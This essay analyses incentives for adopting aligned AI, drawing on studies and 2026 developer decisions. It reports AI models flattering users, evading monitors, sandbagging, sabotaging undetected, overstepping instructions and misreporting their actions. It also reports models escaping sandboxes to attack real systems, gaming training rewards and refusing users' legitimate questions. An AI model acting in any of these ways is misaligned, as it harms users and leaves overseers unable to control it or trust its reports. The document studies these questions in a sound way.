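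Cheng and colleagues first measured how common sycophancy is in 11 leading models. When given thousands of requests for personal advice, the models endorsed the user's actions about 48% more often than human advisers did. The researchers also gave the models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged every one of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases on average.

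They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two, participants imagined themselves in one of four conflicts from the forum and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. One of these experiments also varied whether the reply sounded warm or machine-like, and the other varied whether participants believed a person or an AI had written it. In the third, participants recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with a version of GPT-4o over eight rounds.

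The table gives the estimated effect of a sycophantic reply compared with a critical one, in points on a seven-point scale.

| Participants' rating | Written reply, style varied (804 people) | Written reply, source varied (801 people) | Live chat (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I was in the right" | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
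| Likelihood of returning for similar advice | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

Sycophancy affected people's judgement of the conflict and also made them like the adviser more. In the live chat, participants rated their likelihood of returning 13% higher with the sycophantic model. They also trusted it more, both as a capable adviser and as a moral one. Neither a warmer tone nor believing that a person had written the reply significantly changed how they judged the conflict. Cheng and colleagues conclude that developers have little incentive to reduce sycophancy, because it brings users back despite the harm it causes.

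The comparison exaggerates how much people dislike honesty, though. According to the preprint, the researchers told the non-sycophantic model in the live chat to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". An honest adviser would often say something between approval and condemnation. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments had no neutral condition, explaining that people often took neutral replies as agreement. The results show that people prefer approval to condemnation, but they are weaker evidence about whether people prefer approval to balanced advice.

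In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) asked 500 people to discuss a personal matter with three unlabelled chatbots, one sycophantic, one neutral and one that challenged their views, and then choose which they would most like to continue with. The sycophantic chatbot was chosen by 54.6%, compared with the third expected by chance. People who chose it tended to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, while those who chose the challenging one were more likely to say that it gave the most objective advice. Nearly half of the participants chose one of the other two chatbots, which suggests that there is a market for other kinds, but a company that could sell only one kind would do best with a sycophantic one.

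In a separate three-week study of 1,364 people, Ibrahim and colleagues found that users of a sycophantic chatbot felt more understood as time went on. They also ended up slightly less satisfied with their real social interactions than users of a neutral chatbot (5.51 versus 5.70 out of 7). Users are unlikely to trace such a small change to a chatbot, so they are unlikely to stop using it for that reason.

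### How much flattery do people want?

Other experiments suggest that the demand for sycophancy has a limit. Naveed and Fain instructed GPT-5.4-mini to be objective, mildly sycophantic or strongly sycophantic, and also tested it without special instructions. When a user repeatedly argued for a wrong answer, the objective version answered accurately 81.9% of the time, the version without special instructions 59.6% and the strongly sycophantic version 8.7%.

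About 200 people then discussed policy questions with one of the versions, and about 200 others used one to get feedback on emails they had written. They rated the objective version as significantly less respectful and less satisfying than the other three, but didn't rate either sycophantic version significantly higher than the ordinary one. With only about 50 people per version in each study, Naveed and Fain could easily have missed a small preference for flattery. The final emails were of similar quality in all the groups, so people who disliked the objective version weren't giving up a visibly better result.

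A larger experiment found a slight preference against extra flattery. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, had 1,500 people make decisions such as how to invest money or how much to give to a stranger. Each participant said which way they were leaning and then, in most cases, discussed the decision with a chatbot. The ordinary chatbot was already sycophantic, raising 63% more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. Participants rated a version instructed to be more sycophantic 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable than the ordinary one on a five-point scale. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to want the same chatbot again, although the evidence for this difference is weak.

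The ordinary chatbot did less harm than most experts expected. Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 researchers, and 82.3% predicted that it would push people further in the direction they were already leaning. On average, it moved people in the opposite direction and made their answers more accurate on tasks that had a correct answer, probably because a flattering adviser can still mention a fact the user had overlooked.

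These results probably differ largely because the conversations were about different subjects. Someone describing a quarrel with a friend may want to feel understood, while someone choosing an investment wants to choose well. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, people were more interested in talking to the chatbot about tasks with a correct answer and less interested in talking to it about moral decisions.

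The experiments also compare different things, and their results agree fairly well if people dislike a chatbot that contradicts them but don't want much more flattery than they already get. Conlon and Schwardmann tested 54 other models and found that every one gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it, with no clear trend since 2024. They suggest that companies may already have found the level of sycophancy users like best. If so, the market discourages developers from making their models either more sycophantic or much less so.

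None of the participants paid for a chatbot or kept one for years. People could behave differently with a product they have grown used to, and GPT-4o is the best-known case.

### GPT-4o

OpenAI withdrew the sycophantic update in April 2025 and went back to an earlier version of GPT-4o. On 7 August it launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users protested. Some had built their work around the older model, and others described losing a friend or a source of support and complained that GPT-5 was cold. Within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers, and it soon made GPT-5 warmer.

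OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT the following month, and said only 0.1% of users were still choosing it each day. Users protested again, but this time the company went ahead with the removal.

The demand for GPT-4o's return doesn't show that users wanted a misaligned system. The version they wanted back was not the one OpenAI had withdrawn for sycophancy, and people can value warmth without wanting flattery. They had also lost a familiar product without warning, which annoys customers whatever the product is. The 0.1% figure isn't good evidence that hardly anyone preferred GPT-4o either, because free users couldn't choose it.

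Conlon and Schwardmann's participants, who didn't know which model they were using, preferred the newer GPT-5.2 to GPT-4o and were 5.6 percentage points more likely to want it again. So for a single decision, most people seem to have lost nothing when OpenAI replaced the older model. But the protesters had used GPT-4o for months, and their attachment was strong enough to make OpenAI reverse its decision within days. Developers may therefore find it easier to correct a model's behaviour before users become attached to it.

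### DALL·E 2 and its rivals

Customers can also reject a system because its safeguards get in their way, as DALL·E 2's sometimes did. Two rival image generators, Stable Diffusion and Midjourney, came out around the same time in 2022. In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Leike reports that they launched with fewer safeguards and that more people adopted them.

Leike adds that this is only a correlation, because the products differed in several other ways. For example, Stable Diffusion's developers published its weights, so anyone with a suitable computer could run it for free and build other products on it. Many people also preferred the look of Midjourney's pictures. Finding out how much the safeguards hurt OpenAI would require offering similar customers the same image generator with and without them.

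The example also concerns only safeguards that customers notice. DALL·E 2 is therefore some evidence that people avoid clumsy restrictions, but little evidence of whether they would avoid a model that was better aligned in other respects.

### What businesses buy

A business might choose an AI system more carefully than someone who wants a picture or sympathy from one, because it has more to lose and can afford to run its own tests. InstructGPT's popularity suggests that many customers value a model that tries to follow instructions.

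There is much less evidence about whether businesses pay extra for safety that doesn't make the product more helpful. In McKinsey's 2025 global survey on AI, 51% of respondents whose organisations used AI reported at least one negative consequence, and nearly a third of respondents reported problems caused by inaccuracy. These figures suggest that many businesses have a reason to care about reliability, but they don't show whether any of them changed supplier or paid more as a result.

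Leike argued that customers can easily switch between models they access through an API, an interface that lets their software send requests to a model. But businesses may switch less often than this suggests. Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, reported in 2025 that only 11% of the businesses it surveyed had changed supplier in the past year, while 66% had moved to a newer model from the same supplier. If customers are slow to leave, a developer can bear a small alignment tax, or neglect alignment for a while, without losing many of them.

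A survey can't easily show whether customers choose aligned systems, because a purchasing manager who says that safety is important may still choose the model with the higher benchmark score. Better evidence would come from buyers' choices between two versions of one model sold at different prices, with a credible independent assessment of how well each is aligned. If buyers can't observe alignment, their purchases don't show what they would pay for it.

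### The Department of Defense and Anthropic

In 2026, the US Department of Defense, a very large customer, publicly objected to Anthropic's restrictions on Claude. The department wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes", according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). Anthropic insisted on ruling out the mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons.

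The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the actions that President Trump and the department's secretary, Pete Hegseth, took against Anthropic on 27 February and 3 March. They designated the company a supply chain risk, ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products permanently, and banned defence contractors from doing any business with it, even work unrelated to the military.

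Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts because the government had relied on two different laws. In August the California court ruled against the government. *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'* (Kelley, 2026) reports that the judge found no meaningful threat to national security and called the designation unlawful retaliation. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The law in the California case covers the risk that an "adversary" will compromise a system, whereas the law in the Washington case covers the risk that "any person" will (Mondaq, *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*). After the two rulings, the department could still exclude Anthropic from its own contracts, but the broader ban remained blocked.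 By mid-November Anthropic had asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a critical account of the ruling by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

A contract term limits what a customer may do with a model but does not change how the model behaves. Anthropic could have sold the same model without restrictions, and a company with no objection to autonomous weapons could sell a badly aligned one. The appeals court concluded that the government acted because Anthropic refused a particular contract term. On that account, the dispute was about who decides how the military may use a product, and the department did not reject an aligned system in favour of an unaligned one.

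But the court also considered how Claude behaves. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the judges relied on Claude's refusals to answer researchers' questions at one agency and on Anthropic's claim that a possible military operation would violate its terms of use. The department argued that people could die if a model refused to cooperate during an operation. According to Mondaq, the majority accepted that Anthropic's training could constrain the department even if the company had no access to the model after delivery.

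Whether those refusals were a failure of alignment depends on whose intentions count. If Anthropic wanted Claude to refuse such questions, the model was aligned with its developer but not with its user; otherwise, it was aligned with neither. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reports that Anthropic later resolved the problem, which suggests at least some of the refusals were unintended.

The department complained, in effect, that it could not count on Claude to do what its user intended, so it was demanding one kind of alignment, with the department itself. The case is therefore good evidence that a powerful customer may refuse limits meant to protect other people, but not that customers don't care about alignment. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* points out that the ruling may allow the government to use the law against other American suppliers whose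 restrictions conflict with its operations. A company that hopes to sell to the department now has a reason to offer fewer restrictions, and perhaps to train its models to refuse less. Contractors that prefer Claude may have to stop using it for the department's work, whatever they think of its alignment.

### Agents that exceed their instructions

Businesses have the strongest reason to want aligned systems when they use agents, AI systems that act on their own rather than only answer questions. A chatbot that misreads a request wastes a few minutes, but an agent with access to a company's files can delete them. In July 2025 Replit's programming agent deleted a customer's live database, although he had told it not to make any changes. He described the incident publicly, and Replit's chief executive apologised and announced new safeguards. The customer could see the failure, knew which product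 had caused it and suffered the damage himself, which gave him strong reason to complain and Replit strong reason to respond.

Suppose that an agent saves a business $50 per task, but once in every 1,000 tasks it exceeds its instructions and causes $100,000 of damage. The damage averages $100 per task, so the business is better off without the agent. If a better-aligned agent makes this mistake once in 10,000 tasks, the average damage falls to $10. The better agent is worth $90 more per task than the worse one, but the business would pay at most $40 more for it, because above that it would be better off using neither.

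This works only if the business bears the damage. If $80,000 of the $100,000 falls on other people, the worse agent costs the business $20 per task and is profitable to use, even though it does more harm than good overall. The better agent costs the business $2 per task, so the business would pay only $18 more for it. A supplier whose safeguards added $30 per task would lose the sale.

The business also has to know how often each agent fails. If it tries the worse one on 100 tasks, there is about a 90% chance that it will see no failures. A company that runs 10,000 tasks will see about ten, which is enough to compare suppliers. Large customers could do some of the testing for everyone else by publishing their results, but they may prefer not to disclose their accidents.

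## What have developers done when alignment and release conflicted?

A developer can run an agent on tens of thousands of tasks before selling it, and so may know about faults that customers would need months to find. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic repeatedly had to decide whether to act on what they knew or keep to their plans.

| When and who | What the developer knew | What it did | What caution cost, or would have cost |
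|---|---|---|---|
| February, Anthropic | Claude Mythos Preview was learning to cheat in training | Went back to an earlier version | Three days of training |
| February, Anthropic | Its own policy could force it to stop while rivals carried on | Dropped its pledge to pause | Possibly its place among the leaders |
| April, Anthropic | Faulty training tasks were arriving faster than staff could check them | Froze all changes to the tasks | About a month without new tasks |
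| August, Anthropic | Its models had broken into real computer systems during tests | Paused its riskier training tasks and some tests | Several weeks of that work |
| 3 September, OpenAI | The reasoning of GPT-6 Astra had become harder to monitor | Released it with extra monitoring | A delay to its best model |
| 20 September, OpenAI | A research model had found a way onto the internet | Paused training of its most capable models | 11 days |
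| 28 September, OpenAI | GPT-6.1 Astra overstepped its instructions and misreported its actions | Shelved the release | A launch planned for October |
| November, Anthropic | Its alignment and security fell short of what it wanted for its next model | Delayed the start of training | At least six weeks |

The table includes only decisions that became public, all from two companies. It leaves out any case where a developer found a fault, released the model anyway and told nobody. The table therefore can't show how often developers choose caution, but it gives some idea of which faults made these two companies stop.

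### Releasing GPT-6 Astra

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the most capable model it had broadly deployed, it disclosed that the model was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to put incriminating information there. When testers told it to evade the company's monitors, it could deliberately do badly on a test without being caught, and it sometimes carried out sabotage undetected. The model's system card calls the drop in monitorability "substantial", according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

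OpenAI understood the value of the readable reasoning it was losing. Gizmodo pointed out that the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and several colleagues had signed a 2025 paper that described such reasoning as a valuable but "fragile" way to monitor AI agents.

OpenAI justified releasing Astra by arguing that the model behaved better, even though its reasoning revealed less. In a simulation of more than 54,000 tasks from OpenAI's own programming work, Astra received roughly half as many flags as Sol for the more serious kinds of misbehaviour. OpenAI had seen Astra evade monitoring mostly when instructed to. The company also began monitoring every outside use of Astra in which the model operates tools, "with significant compute cost". This extra computing is an alignment tax, which OpenAI accepted but did not quantify.

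The number of flags is weaker evidence than it seems if the monitors relied partly on the model's reasoning. Suppose Sol misbehaves in 100 tasks and the monitors flag 80 of them, while Astra misbehaves in 80 and the monitors flag 40. Astra would then receive half as many flags as Sol, although it misbehaved only a fifth less often. Monitors can also check a model's actions, so they can detect some misbehaviour, such as deleting files, whatever the model writes. But it is hard to interpret a drop in flags separately from a drop in monitorability.

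Tests by the UK's AI Security Institute also complicate OpenAI's claim. The institute found that, in simulations, Astra was more likely than Sol to carry out unauthorised supply-chain attacks, which compromise software the target relies on, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. Both results could be right, because a model can improve on the tasks its developer measures and get worse on others.

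Some critics worried more about what other companies would do. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses looped Transformers, a design that runs text through the same layers of the network several times, which lets a model do more of its thinking before it writes anything. Several experts told the magazine they feared that OpenAI had made the technique respectable and that rivals would take it further, until nobody could follow a model's reasoning, though they said it did not necessarily make Astra itself harder to monitor. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, told Pachocki that even if OpenAI went no further, "others might". A leading developer that partly gives up a safeguard can thus affect adoption elsewhere, by making the safeguard harder for others to keep.

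### Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra

Less than four weeks later, OpenAI shelved Astra's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, which was meant to handle longer and more complex work with less human help. In tests it sometimes carried on without asking for permission, used outside tools when this was unsafe and gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done. It did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, according to Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, which summarises the original Wall Street Journal report.

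*OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying, "For anything regarding safety and alignment, there's a trade-off." The new model was less "lazy", meaning less likely to give up when a task became difficult. Mint reports that OpenAI had to choose between making the model more persistent and keeping it from taking unsafe or unauthorised actions. Persistence and rule-breaking are easy to confuse in training. An agent that gets past a locked folder to finish its task may be showing good persistence or may be breaking a rule, and a reward for finishing the task does not distinguish between them.

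OpenAI's two September decisions differed even though both models had become worse in some respect that matters for safety. One possible explanation is that customers are more likely to notice one fault than the other. An agent that oversteps its instructions and then misreports what it did is a defective product to the customer using it, but customers may never find out that an agent reasons less legibly, because that mainly affects those who oversee the model. The decisions therefore fit the earlier argument that companies have more reason to fix faults that their customers complain about. But two decisions are too few to establish a pattern, and OpenAI may simply have judged that Astra was safe enough overall and that its successor wasn't.

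OpenAI also had less to lose from the shelving than a company with an ageing product and a stronger rival would have. The decision came the day before its annual developer conference and meant giving up a launch, but OpenAI could keep selling GPT-6 Astra.

Refusing to release a misaligned model is also different from adopting an aligned one that is less competitive. By holding back GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI kept a system it did not trust from its users. To show that it would accept an alignment tax, it would have to release a version that stays within its instructions but gives up on hard tasks more often, even though some customers would prefer a rival's more persistent agent. OpenAI will not have to make that choice if engineers can make the model both persistent and obedient.

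### What the pauses were for

OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their training in the summer of 2026, after their models broke into other organisations' computers. In July, OpenAI models taking a security test escaped their sandbox, an isolated environment meant to contain them, and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. In August, Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI had responded by pausing frontier training and moving resources towards safety.

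Anthropic searched its own records and on 30 July reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems. It paused only some of its training, and was the second of the leading developers to reveal a pause, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the company paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. An environment consists of a practice task, the simulated setting in which a model attempts it, and the rule for scoring the result. The company also suspended outside organisations' security tests of its unreleased models, and briefly suspended its own.

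During the pause, Anthropic built a classifier that detects a model's attempts to break out of a test, blocks them and alerts a person. It had to adapt the classifier for use in training, because a model that loses reward whenever it is caught might learn to avoid detection rather than to stay inside the test. By the end of August, most of the training had resumed, though some high-risk environments still needed manual review.

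OpenAI's second pause began after 20 September, when a research model in training used a configuration error to reach a public chatbot on the internet. A monitoring system raised an alarm after 15 minutes, but the training run continued for about two and a half hours before OpenAI stopped it. The company then had teams of AI agents try to escape from its research environments. They succeeded by finding previously unknown faults in open-source software and mistakes in how OpenAI had set up its own services. OpenAI fixed these and resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

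Both companies spent much of this time on containment, which limits the damage a misaligned model can do but does not make it better aligned. Anthropic blamed the July incidents on poor security and on two faults in the models. The models had reasoned their way to the false conclusion that real systems were simulated, and they would do harm to complete a narrow task. A locked sandbox corrects neither fault, but it is sensible to start there because engineers can close a network connection in days, while nobody yet knows how to remove these faults reliably.

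The pauses also show how much a developer's caution can depend on somebody else's disclosure. Anthropic's earliest incident happened in April and went unnoticed for about three months. The company began reviewing its records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its own failure. In a letter to Anthropic, the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, complained that nothing in the company's account suggests it would otherwise have caught the incidents. Anthropic has since conceded that its checks before release gave no warning of misalignment this severe. It has added new checks, including a deliberately broken security exercise that a model can solve only by going out of bounds.

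### Anthropic's pledge and its delay

In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it will handle dangerous capabilities, and dropped its promise to stop training models that crossed certain danger thresholds unless it had adequate safeguards. Under the new version, it promises to put safeguards in place, publish safety evaluations and regularly explain how it is handling the risks. The company's reason, quoted in PC Gamer, is that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, the result could be "a world that is less safe". Any company that believes it is the careful one can use this argument from inaction risk.

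Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The change therefore matters most in a close race, when a developer has the strongest reason to skip a precaution and a promise to pause would have been most useful.

The post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* defends the new approach. It accepts that people who distrust AI companies have good reason to want rigid rules, because flexible ones leave room for motivated reasoning. But it argues that AI changes quickly, so a company that binds itself years ahead may have to do things that no longer help. For instance, a rule written in 2023 might require a particular test long after models had learned to recognise it, leaving staff less time for better ones. This is a good argument for letting a company revise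 its tests, but a less convincing one for dropping the promise to stop, which does not become outdated in the same way.

Anthropic now publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap with goals for security, safeguards, alignment and policy. Outsiders can see whether the company meets a goal, but the company does not have to stop training if it misses one.

Later in the year, Anthropic acted more cautiously than the new policy alone would suggest. It postponed pretraining its next model from November to January because it had decided that the next generation needed better alignment and security than it could then provide. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that no incident had prompted the delay, in an explanation reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees to safety and security projects.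 *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company announced an experiment in which it will wait 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier" before using it for research meant to make later models more capable.

Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic's lead were three months, the delay would use up half of it. A late model can also soon hurt sales. Anthropic's prospectus, published in October before the company sold shares to the public, showed that more than 80% of the previous quarter's revenue came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*.

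The delay looks smaller given how fast Anthropic is improving its models. METR reviewed the company's internal data, interviewed its staff, and estimated that it was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. If all progress stopped for six weeks, Anthropic would still advance about 1.8 times as far in a year as it would have at the old pace. Progress doesn't stop during the delay, because the company can keep improving its existing models.

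Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, makes a more basic objection, pointing out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule and that Anthropic alone decides when its security and alignment are good enough to begin. The author accepts that something was postponed, because the prospectus had already mentioned a delay of "more than a month" and a false statement there would carry legal risk. But Anthropic kept releasing the products customers were waiting for: Claude Opus 5.5 in September and new versions of its Fable and Mythos models on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading.

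The same post describes a less publicised case in which the developer probably gave up more. Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had held Mythos back from February to June, and had likely lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". By his account, the company accepted this delay just as it was dropping the pledge that might have required it.

In November Anthropic was also holding back the general release of some newer models, but this was because its safeguards were too weak to prevent misuse, according to Entrepreneur's *Anthropic CEO Says the Company Is Holding Back New AI Models*. A perfectly aligned model that did whatever its users asked could also need to be held back, so this is evidence of caution but not of a willingness to make sacrifices for alignment in particular.

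### From research to production

Holding a model back is the most visible kind of caution. Much of adoption is the duller work of moving a technique that works in an experiment into the process a company uses to make its products.

Anthropic ran an experiment with automated researchers in which Claude developed fixes for ten known alignment failures. It is a useful test because the same company did the research and makes the product, so nobody had to persuade a rival or a customer to adopt the fixes. Even so, Anthropic lists several reasons why the fixes weren't ready for use. The failures were narrower than those that arise in its products. The researchers rejected a fix only if it damaged one of a limited set of abilities chosen beforehand, so an accepted fix could have made the model worse at something they didn't measure. Some failures are also too rare or too new to have a benchmark.

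When Anthropic published the results in August, it planned to study the approach on "production-grade models" but had not yet done so. The experiment therefore gives no example of a fix that went from the automated researchers into a released model. It also doesn't show a company refusing a working technique, because the missing evidence is partly technical. A product team would want to know whether a fix survives further training and what else it changes, and finding out takes time and computing power.

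Anthropic's efforts to stop its models from cheating in training are better documented. If a practice task contains a loophole, a model can earn the reward without doing the work, and it may go on to cheat elsewhere. Anthropic has built tools to detect such cheating since Claude Sonnet 3.7, and it eventually automated the review of every environment before and during training. In February 2026, the tools helped the company respond quickly when engineers noticed that Mythos Preview was writing notes to an imaginary "reviewer" and adding excessive disclaimers to collect a reward meant to encourage honesty. The engineers discarded three days of training, changed the environments and resumed from an earlier point.

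By spring, Anthropic was producing environments faster than it could vet them, and a person had to decide what to do about each one its vetting system flagged. In April the company stopped all changes for about a month, rebuilt the process and found problems in more than 10% of the environments it was using. Some faulty environments still got through afterwards because human reviewers mistook the warnings for false alarms.

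To test how much this work helped, Anthropic deliberately trained a large model on 80 real environments in which cheating was possible. In simulations, the resulting model broke out of its sandbox, attacked other organisations' systems, tampered with its own reward and gave advice on making biological weapons in order to satisfy a grader. None of the public Claude models that Anthropic put through the security simulations misbehaved as badly. This is good evidence that faulty environments can cause serious misalignment and that removing them is worthwhile. It is weaker evidence that Anthropic has removed enough of them, because the models it trained with these precautions still broke into real systems during tests.

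A developer can also adopt a safeguard without applying it to all of its operations. Anthropic first deployed models with classifiers against biological weapons in May 2025, but The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company did not run them on its contractors' conversations until April 2026. Cost is an unlikely explanation, because the company was already paying to run the classifiers for its customers. The technique worked and the developer had chosen to use it, so neither race models nor the alignment tax would have predicted this eleven-month gap.

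### What outsiders can count

Most of this evidence comes from the companies themselves. The simplest independent check is to count how many have published policies for handling severe risks. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish such policies, and four more joined later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) collects these policies and lists twelve companies that had published one by December 2025, so at least eight of the twenty had not.

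Counting policies measures only the easiest part of adoption. Anthropic was on the list before it dropped its pledge and would still qualify today, because it replaced one published policy with another. A company can also publish a good policy and not follow it.

The Future of Life Institute also tries to measure practice in its AI Safety Index. For the July 2025 edition, it gathered evidence on 33 indicators in six areas from public documents and a questionnaire, and independent experts used that evidence to grade the companies. Anthropic received a C+, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C−, and xAI and Meta a D each. The Chinese companies Zhipu AI and DeepSeek failed. No company scored above a D for its plans to keep very powerful AI under control. The grades predate all the decisions in the table. They also partly measure openness, because a company that discloses more gives the graders more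 to reward.

Evaluators learn more when a company gives them internal access. In a 2026 pilot review at OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research found several new weaknesses in the company's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had since fixed every weakness affecting the safeguards it relies on in production, but the reviewers had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Counting published policies would not have revealed these weaknesses. But a review like this covers one company at a time and requires that company's permission, so it can't yet be used to rank companies.

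### Why did they hold back?

A developer that expects to profit from caution will behave much like one that thinks caution is right, and Amodei openly relies on this. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes a "Race to the Top", in which a company shows that a responsible practice is possible and market forces push others to copy it. When someone accepts a job at Anthropic because of such a practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He writes that after a few candidates have done so, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice.

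This is a plausible way for alignment techniques to spread without a law or an agreement, partly because companies compete for scarce researchers. But the evidence is Amodei's recollection, and he names no practice that spread this way. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the idea but suspects that some candidates praise the practice to fit in at Anthropic, which would lead rivals to overestimate how much it matters to recruits. He also objects that Anthropic's strategy makes others race on capabilities as well as on safety, which he thinks is not worthwhile when a company can set an example on safety from second place.

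Fear of lawsuits could produce the same decisions. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that people could sue it over harm its models cause, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. OpenAI's lawyers presumably had similar worries about an agent that exceeds its authority and misreports what it has done. Liability makes even a purely selfish company willing to accept a higher alignment tax.

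A desire for publicity is just as hard to rule out. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day Amodei announced the delay. *Same Song, New Ticker* notes that a major stock index added the company that day, forcing some funds to buy its shares, so the rise doesn't show that investors liked the delay, though it does suggest that the delay didn't alarm them. The company may also describe its caution differently to different audiences. Mowshowitz (2026) concluded from the prospectus, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, that Anthropic was playing down its willingness to bear real costs for safety and that it would slow frontier development only if the whole industry did. A month later, Amodei presented the delay to the public as a voluntary sacrifice.

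Employees at OpenAI and Anthropic, who can see more than investors, disagree about their leaders. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* says some fear that executives will put commercial interests ahead of safety, citing an Axios report based on accounts from more than two dozen people. OpenAI replied that it had introduced safety requirements that could slow future releases. Anthropic said that it may hold a model back even at a commercial cost.

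The best evidence that a company acted from conscience would be an expensive precaution, taken in private, against a fault that neither customers nor courts would notice. Anthropic's decision in February to discard three days of training comes fairly close, because it came before the summer's incidents and the company did not describe it publicly until August. But discarding the training cost little, and a model that fills its answers with disclaimers and notes to an imaginary reviewer would have annoyed paying customers, so a company that cared only about its product might have done the same.

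## What could bring reluctant actors to use aligned systems?

Governments, customers and rivals don't need to know whether a company has a conscience in order to influence it. They can change what it gains by skipping an alignment technique. In the earlier example of two rival developers, the technique costs each of them $1 billion and saves it $1.5 billion on average in disasters, but $2 billion of business depends on launching first. Whatever the rival does, a developer that skips the technique is better off by

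1 + 2 − 1.5 = 1.5

billion dollars. The table shows how this figure changes, again in billions, when someone removes an obstacle. If it is negative, the developer does better by using the technique. The last row compares both developers using the technique with both skipping it.

| Change | Cost of technique | Business at stake | Saved on disasters | Gain from skipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
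| Technique costs nothing but takes as long | 0 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Technique costs nothing and causes no delay | 0 | 0 | 1.5 | −1.5 |
| Developer bears $120 billion of the damage, not $50 billion | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.6 | −0.6 |
| Both developers have to use the technique | 1.0 | 0 | 1.5 | −0.5 |

Ignorance can add to any of these obstacles. The developer that doubted the danger expected the technique to save it only $0.05 billion, so it would think it gains $2.95 billion by skipping the technique. Better evidence would lower that figure to $1.5 billion, but the developer would still choose to skip it.

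### Cheaper and shared techniques

Cheaper techniques would reduce the expense of using aligned systems, but delay may be a bigger obstacle than money. In the example, halving the delay would help exactly as much as a subsidy covering the full $1 billion.

Sharing a technique openly saves each developer the expense of inventing it, which is part of Leike's development tax. It reduces the performance tax less, because every developer still pays for the extra computation each time its model produces an answer.

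Governments and charitable foundations could pay for more of the research. Guest and colleagues recommend that these funders favour work that does a lot to reduce large-scale risks relative to how much more useful it makes AI. Companies already have good reason to make their products more useful, so grants for that might only replace money they would have spent themselves. Guest and colleagues suggest that funders ask applicants to explain in detail why their project reduces risk in particular, and have critics test the explanation.

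Sharing a finding about alignment can also help rivals build more capable systems, which increases the danger if the finding advances capabilities more than safeguards. Guest and colleagues call this the relative progress problem. One response is to share such findings only with people who work on safeguards, but this makes the findings harder to check and build on, and they think it will often be the wrong choice. Restricting access also hinders adoption, because the developers least interested in safety are the least likely to receive the findings.

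### Standards and outside audits

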